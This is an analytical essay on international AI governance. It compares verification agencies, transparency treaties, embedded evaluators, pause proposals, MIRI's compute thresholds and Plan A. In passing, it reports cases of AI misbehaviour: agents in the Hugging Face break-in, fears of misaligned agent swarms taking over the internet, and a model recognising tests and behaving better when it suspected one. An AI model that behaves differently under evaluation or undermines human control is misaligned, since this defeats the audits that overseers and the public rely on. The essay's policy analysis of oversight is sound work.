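| What inspectors may do | Inspect systems, require audits, test compliance | Monitor chips remotely, later visit data centres and run tests | Assess national rules and how well the regulator enforces them |
| Who decides | The authority, with no voting rule given | National regulators decide on each run; the agency judges compliance | The organisation certifies; countries impose the trade limits |
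| What members gain | Lower risk, with no separate reward | Advanced chips and help with using AI | Trade with other certified countries |

### One training run under Belfield's design

Suppose a company in a member country plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold. The company has 100,000 H100 chips, so the run will take about ten weeks if they operate at half their rated speed.

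The company tells its national regulator how large the training run will be, where it will happen and when it will start. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators write for nuclear power plants. The safety case sets out what the company expects the model to be able to do, what the dangers are, how the weights will be protected and which tests are planned. Outside assessors may examine it. If they find, for example, that a disloyal employee could easily copy the weights, the regulator withholds permission until the company fixes the problem. The international agency wrote the standard that the regulator applies, but it has no vote on the case.

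Once training begins, auditors also look for unreported runs. In one scheme Belfield describes, they send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with something else. If an operator is secretly using a tenth of the chips it reports as idle, 50 random puzzles have a 99.5% chance of reaching at least one of those in use. But the auditors learn only whether a chip is busy, so they would miss an operator who described secret training as ordinary work for customers.

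The regulator has outside experts test the model during training and again before release. If the finished model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator can block its release or demand further training and stronger safeguards first. But the weights already exist by then, so thieves could steal them, and a ban on release would not by itself stop the company from using the model internally.

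Suppose instead that the safety case is poor, but the government tells its regulator to approve the run to stay ahead of a rival. The agency cannot overrule the approval. It can declare the country non-compliant, and other countries can then stop selling it chips. But the company already has its 100,000 chips and will finish the run in ten weeks, while a ban on new chips takes years to do serious damage. The chip agreement could deter a government thinking several years ahead, but it could not stop this run.

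Belfield mentions a technology that might let the agency stop a training run. Manufacturers could build chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party regularly renews a digital certificate. If the agency issued the certificates, it could end a run by refusing to renew them. Governments would then have to accept that foreigners could switch off their largest data centres, and I doubt that either the United States or China would accept that at present.

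### Should an agency or governments do the inspecting?

National regulators have some advantages as inspectors because they can compel a company to cooperate and they keep its trade secrets inside the country. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing such secrets, as Belfield recounts, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

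Certifying national regulators is less reliable when the government itself breaks the rules. Wasil gives the example of a country that instructs an advanced AI system to develop new biological weapons, in which case the regulator would be working for the offender. An organisation that certified regulators might notice a weak one, but would have trouble noticing a dishonest one unless it could visit the companies itself. Certification therefore seems adequate for accidents and misuse by private individuals, but much less so for a race between governments.

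Rival governments could also check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The Soviet government objected to inspectors on its territory, so the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying, which didn't require permission. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Countries without such satellites would also have to rely on the great powers' reports, whereas an agency could report to all its members.

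In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more modest recommendations, which grew out of a long-running US–Chinese dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants to let only humans authorise AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

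These measures could stop an accident from turning into a war without requiring either country to open its data centres. But they would do little about what companies are building, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Even the hotline might not work, since Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, according to The Straits Times.

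Inspectors will need rules specific enough to check, such as "report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" rather than "train AI safely", which gives them nothing to measure. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that inspectors can check.

A more radical option is to give an international body a monopoly on the dangerous work, as the Baruch Plan would have done for nuclear energy. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that this would need less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. One reason may be that any large training run elsewhere would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it, not judge its safety. The paper compares this option with non-proliferation and a verification-based system, and concludes that it is too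 soon to tell which is most feasible.

### Who would control the agency?

If every country had one vote in the agency, countries with almost no frontier AI could outvote the United States and China, which have nearly all of it. Neither seems likely to give such a majority the power to stop its largest projects.

At the other extreme, Altman's forum would put the United States in charge. This would be quicker to set up, and American companies might find it easier to accept. But China would have little reason to trust an American-led body's assurances that American companies were following the rules. Belfield acknowledges that his chip agreement could draw a similar complaint. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when he wrote, might resent a system that divides the world into countries that are allowed to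 have advanced AI and countries that are not.

Giving each great power a veto would probably get them to join, but a veto over everything would also let them block investigations of themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it, so no country can block an inspection on its own. An AI agency could use the same rule for inspections and still let the United States and China veto new standards. That would make the standards slow to change, which is a serious drawback because better training methods keep making compute thresholds out of date.

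### Should the same agency promote AI?

Belfield wants an international AI agency to copy the IAEA's dual mandate of promoting a technology and preventing its misuse. The agency would help members acquire skills and computing infrastructure, and would organise joint projects that use AI for public benefit. Without such benefits, a country with no frontier AI companies would take on obligations and gain little except a safer world, which it would enjoy even if it didn't join.

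An agency that both promotes a technology and regulates it has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it could not be strict with an industry it was trying to build. An AI agency that attracted members by offering them better models would have a similar reason to approve those models. Offering the models' weights could also be dangerous, since a member could copy them and then leave. Access over the internet to a model on someone else's servers is safer, because the supplier can cut it off.

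A dual mandate would also be hard to reconcile with a pause. Belfield says his agency would promote frontier AI development and not try to prevent it, so a treaty to halt that development would need a different body or mandate. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a narrower agency focused on existential risk.

Governments could also assign inspections and the distribution of benefits to separate organisations. Belfield reports that before France's 2025 AI summit, its organiser Anne Bouverot called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation to set binding standards. Members would still have a reason to follow the rules if the fund helped only countries that the standards body had found compliant.

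## What would a treaty on transparency and safety audits require?

A transparency treaty would require each state to make its AI developers report certain facts and let outsiders check them. Companies could keep building more capable systems, so governments could sign without first agreeing on how capable AI should be allowed to become. A government that would never let an international agency stop its training runs might still agree to disclose them.

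The duties described here come from existing laws, Belfield's design and proposals by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A company would probably report to its national regulator, and the government would then pass a version without trade secrets to a treaty body or to the other parties.

### Who would report what, and to whom

A treaty would first require registration, because auditors can't examine a project they don't know about. As in Belfield's design, companies would declare large training runs and large data centres to their regulator. The regulator could then compare the two, in a rough version of the IAEA's material accounting. For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If developers declared training runs there totalling 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner would have to explain the other 10²⁷ as customers' work,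 smaller experiments or idle time. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but it has no matching register of chips.

Developers would also publish a safety policy saying which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. California's SB 53 requires this of the largest frontier developers and lets the state fine a company that breaks its own policy. But the company writes the policy, and a vague one is easy to comply with. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. He doubts that any law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. A treaty could at least list minimum contents, such as the AI abilities that would oblige a company to stop.

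Amodei bases his plan for testing AI models before release on aviation. In June 2026 he proposed that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). But a check at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. Amodei's November proposals would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

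Unlike testers, who examine a model, auditors examine the company. They read training records and interview staff to check whether it follows its safety policy, then report to the regulator and publish what they can. If a company failed an audit, the regulator could set a deadline for fixing the problems, fine the company or block the model's release. At its strictest, it could stop the company from using the model internally or training it further. The treaty would matter most if the regulator did nothing, because the other parties could then find the government itself in breach, as the IAEA's Board does when a country breaks its safeguards agreement.

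Serious incidents need faster reports. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives a developer two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Regulators could then warn other countries, and the United States and China have already agreed on a channel for AI incidents. This system is weak because it relies on companies to report things that embarrass them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

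Regulators would also want to hear from employees, because insiders can reveal what inspectors miss, as they did in Iran. A treaty could require governments to let employees take safety concerns directly to a regulator and to punish companies that retaliate. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A useful rule would have to specify which confidential information employees may share and with whom. Reporting across borders would be harder, since an engineer who took evidence about a national AI project to a foreign agency could be charged with spying.

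### What a treaty could build on

| | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, within one US state | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | No | Developers that choose to answer | Partly, through its questions |
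| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, for states that ratify it | Governments, and companies through national measures | Not specifically |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest base for a treaty. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take a model off the EU market. American and Chinese companies have to comply if they want European customers. But the Act exempts military AI and relies on developers to do most of the testing. Illinois requires outside audits, although Congress could override the state's law.

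The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Developers answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. A treaty could use the same format and add audits of the answers.

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty of the four. It opened for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report on what they have done. It lets governments exempt national security and provides for no inspectors, and China did not help negotiate it. Negotiators could copy its legal form, but they would have to write the audit rules themselves.

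### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a swarm of more capable but equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. This was a guess about systems that did not yet exist, but he had access to Anthropic's unreleased work when he made it.

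Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
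- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers and answer to the state, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Under the third step, China would therefore have to open its laboratories while remaining cut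 off from the best hardware, a worse bargain than the NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Later that month, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and it is weaker than Anthropic's commitment because an external auditor need not have an employee's access.

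In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had by November turned his plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The last two go beyond transparency. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. If the delay applied to every generation, 90 days would allow at most four generations a year, and 60 days would allow at most six. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls these periods "too fast" and says nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

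### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

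METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, comes closer to what the letter asked for. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

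| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice, with six staff for four months | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
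| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then agreed that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Apollo can publish what OpenAI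 employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The larger gap may be that, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

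American companies also chose all of these evaluators. China would have little reason to accept METR's word about Anthropic, so a treaty would need evaluators whom both governments trust. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, and it would be unlikely to show more to a team that included Chinese inspectors.

### Can an audit establish that a model is safe?

Even auditors with full access could miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Auditors who try 1,000 independent tasks have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, but customers who give the model a million tasks will see it about 100 times. Auditors improve their odds by searching for situations likely to cause trouble, but they may not think of the right ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that test results are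 hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. Results become even less reliable when many AI agents work together, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic and two outside organisations examined the model in 2025, it said it suspected a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this awareness, it misbehaved more in some cases but still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the awareness explained only part of its good behaviour. The experiment suggests that auditors can partly correct for the problem if they have access to a model's internals, which is a reason to give them that access.

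Auditors are also short of time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or overconfident. Their investigation still gave outsiders a much better account of the attack than they would otherwise have had. An audit can reveal a danger more reliably than it can rule one out, so regulators should treat a clean report as weak evidence of safety.

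Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case regulation is unworkable because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they warn that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strongest against a treaty that lets a model proceed whenever auditors find nothing wrong. It is weaker if developers must show that a model is safe and regulators can refuse approval when the evidence is poor, though regulators under pressure from a race might accept poor evidence.

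### Would disclosure lead to limits?

Supporters of disclosure hope it will build the trust needed for stricter rules. Governments would learn how many chips their rivals have and how many training runs they conduct, inspectors would gain experience, and a false declaration would become riskier. The ozone treaties developed this way, from shared data to binding limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also proposes reaching a halt in stages. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the idea some theoretical support, because the two firms in it can sustain restraint more easily when neither can hide its newest capabilities for long.

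But a government can also learn from disclosure that its rival is about to overtake it. Two governments that learned they were nearly level could speed up, as in Roussel and colleagues' model when the expected harm is low. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, information alone will not stop them. The ozone precedent is also weaker than it looks, because no country expected ozone-depleting chemicals to give it a decisive military advantage.

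A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A transparency treaty could take a middle course by specifying in advance which audit findings would require every party to stop a type of training. Negotiators would still have to settle many of the questions that make a pause difficult, including who decides whether an audit has produced such a finding.

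Without such a clause, companies decide how much to slow down. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei promises to make legislation a priority, but Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of what the November essay asks for. According to Common Dreams, that industry draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, although it could move when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Until it does, American negotiators could offer China little more than their companies' voluntary promises.

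## What would an agreed pause forbid?

A transparency treaty need not limit how capable AI becomes, but negotiators of a pause have to specify which activities must stop and what would allow them to resume. People use "pause" for at least four different arrangements, and the more detailed plans combine them.

| Type of pause | What must stop | When it may resume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term moratorium | Training of systems above some level | On a set date | The open letter of March 2023 |
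| Cap on training size | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | If the parties raise the cap | The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Improvement faster than an agreed pace | Slower work never stops | Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next |
| Ban until safety is shown | Building a given kind of system | When a safety condition is met | The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 |

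### What the open letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit.

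The letter did not define "powerful". The six months passed without a pause, but a company observing one could have stayed just below GPT-4's level, or spent the time buying chips and improving its methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run after six months would achieve what previously took about 1.7 times as much compute, so developers would recover some of the lost progress with their first run after the pause.

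The Statement on Superintelligence, which had tens of thousands of signatories by late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The statement targets superintelligence, so companies could keep training larger models as long as none of them was superintelligent. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a treaty based on the statement would need to set its limit some distance below that level. It would also need someone to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

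### Caps on size and limits on speed

A cap on training compute is relatively easy to check, but it doesn't halt progress by itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that models would keep improving even under a cap below the amounts developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would get better.

Other proposals would limit the speed of AI development, including the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay. As with the yearly limit that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, it is hard to decide what to measure. Inspectors could easily check Amodei's 60-to-90-day period, but a company could respond by making each generation of models a bigger advance.

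Governments could also limit the compute that goes into research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists measures that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, would like to see. One is a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. A company with 500,000 H100s could then use 100,000 for research. The rule would slow a company that currently uses more than a fifth of its compute for research, but its research compute would still double whenever it doubled its stock of chips.

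### MIRI's thresholds

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft in November 2025. It combines a cap on training size with a ban that would last until the danger has passed, which they think could take decades. They want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the parties would treat any unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would only have to show that a company broke a limit, not what it intended.

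Scher and colleagues set the limits in FLOP. The table adds how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each limit if each chip ran at half its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Limit | What it means | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | About 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of a finished model may not exceed this | Nearly five months |
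| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training of a new model may not exceed this | About four years |

Sixteen chips at half speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days, to perform 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long.

The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other hardware, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. It would make the upper training threshold much harder to cross secretly than the lower one. Someone secretly training a new model on 16 chips would need about four years to reach the prohibited level, by which time the chips would be old, but could pass the 10²² mark in just over two weeks.

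A cheater could also use less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. The draft accounts for this by counting either total operations or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Counted this way, the 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two years.

Linking several small clusters would be a more serious evasion. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, working together perfectly, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on the same job. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, to make training across many sites harder.

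### Which models would the limits have stopped?

The upper threshold is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the threshold allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, took five times the threshold. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a company could still train a model with that much compute if it had permission.

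Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The 2023 letter would have let companies train systems up to GPT-4's level, while MIRI's draft would stop them at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Belfield would begin extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit.

These comparisons make the draft look a little harsher than it is. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today is better than one trained with the same amount several years ago, and Scher and colleagues expect such models to improve further before any agreement takes effect. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

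People could go on using models that exist when the agreement begins, so the draft sets a separate, tighter limit on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first long run. It counts any new training of an older model as post-training. Without that rule, a company could take a model built with 10²⁶ FLOP, add just under 10²⁴ more, and perhaps end up with something considerably more dangerous than a new model trained within the limit. The tighter limit reduces this problem, but someone with stolen weights and 16 unmonitored H100s could still reach the post-training limit in under five months.

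### Getting permission for a training run

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft related to the MIRI one, explains how permission would work between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Before the run, the government would send an international agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The developer could begin if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. A government could appeal if it thought the delay excessive.

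During training, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. Developers could make only small changes that the agency had approved in advance. This is much stricter than Belfield's design, which leaves each training run to a national regulator.

The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, allowing larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

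Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. That deadline is very short, because the inspectorate does not yet exist. The limit is a compromise, because it is twice the eight chips that the book describes as clearly safe.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it because better methods would let developers get around the limits on compute. A cluster of 16 H100s running for a year performs about 2.5 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). If methods became three times as efficient each year, after about five and a half years that cluster could do what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. Eventually consumer computers would be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor people's homes or give up enforcing the limits.

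Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or almost two years of average progress. Governments might get little warning of another jump that size. A completely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips, and the draft's limits would then restrict the wrong thing.

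The restrictions would cover research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to check. *The Closing Window* (2026), which starts from the MIRI regime, gives the example of research on spreading a training run across many sites. Developers could use only methods on an approved list for runs large enough to need permission, so a new technique in the training code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

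The draft doesn't restrict techniques that leave a finished model's weights unchanged, such as writing better instructions for it. Developers could therefore still find new uses for old models, and perhaps new dangers.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, which would make it easier to supervise. But the research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to write as law. Researchers often cannot predict whether an improvement to a medical or self-driving system will also help general-purpose AI, so a rule broad enough to cover all the dangerous work would also stop a lot of harmless work.

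### The US–Chinese council

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to agree to every new measure, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that proposes changes and coordinates the inspections. Other countries could join the agreement and perhaps later the council, but they could not outvote the first two.

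Under this rule, a threshold stays where it is if the two disagree about raising it, so a deadlock keeps the prohibition in place. But a deadlock could also prevent them from lowering a threshold that better methods had made unsafe. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, though the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Consensus is riskier for inspections, because the council must approve challenge inspections and, as the article on the council is worded, the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own satellites and intelligence services, which the draft protects. The book's website proposes a different council of 15 members, a majority of whom could order a challenge inspection. That would make violations harder to hide, but it would give the United States and China much less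 reason to join.

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions over time, as arms-control agreements have usually done. The annotations on the book's website advise against smaller first steps, saying that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. A gradual approach is easier to begin, but during its early stages developers would keep training the more capable systems that the final agreement is supposed to prevent.

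### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI become much more capable before development stops. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China negotiate a slowdown. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, it would have arrived in 2030.

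They reach their agreement in 2029, and each country declares its AI chips. The whole world then temporarily stops training new models, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide that quotes the original at length. Data centres can keep running existing models. This first halt gives negotiators time to agree on permanent rules.

Training then restarts in data centres that both countries can audit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the project writes that in the early 2030s the two governments set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still do the training and sell the results.

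The long pause begins in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives its planned length as five years. During that time, very large numbers of these systems would work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. If they hadn't solved alignment by 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

The scenario's "slowdown" still allows very rapid economic growth. The economy grows by about 85% in a year even before the long pause. The governments then use tradable limits on compute to keep growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, companies could use only the models they already had and new ones trained on less compute than DeepSeek-R1.

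Plan A has three other main terms:

- Developers publish their frontier research, including how they design, train and align their models. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep the finished weights secret.
- Companies in several countries may catch up with the leaders, so that no government or company controls the only advanced AI.
- If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the computing capacity they have built since it began.

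The term on destroying data centres deals with a problem the pause creates, which is that countries keep building data centres while they hold AI at the same level. Kokotajlo thinks that if the agreement failed, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. With a hundred times as much, a 100-day training run would take one day.

Each country would regulate its own companies and check the other's regulation, so there would be no global regulator. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for lacking decision procedures. The criticism seems fair. Plan A describes in detail how each side would see and threaten the other's data centres, but the passage quoted in the unofficial summary says only that if one side dislikes the other's research, they will talk and perhaps agree to ban it. A ceiling that rises every few months would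 require many such decisions.

Plan A's authors put the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse. He has also changed his mind and now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

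### Where MIRI and Plan A disagree

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When restrictions begin | As soon as governments agree | 2029 in the scenario |
| What is limited | Training compute and research | Capability, with a ceiling that rises until 2035 |
| Most capable new AI allowed | Whatever 10²⁴ FLOP can produce with approved methods | The level of top human experts |
| Research on better AI | Largely forbidden | Allowed, but in public |
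| Who decides | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto | National regulators, with few rules for joint decisions |
| Expected length | Possibly decades | Five years for the main pause, or longer |

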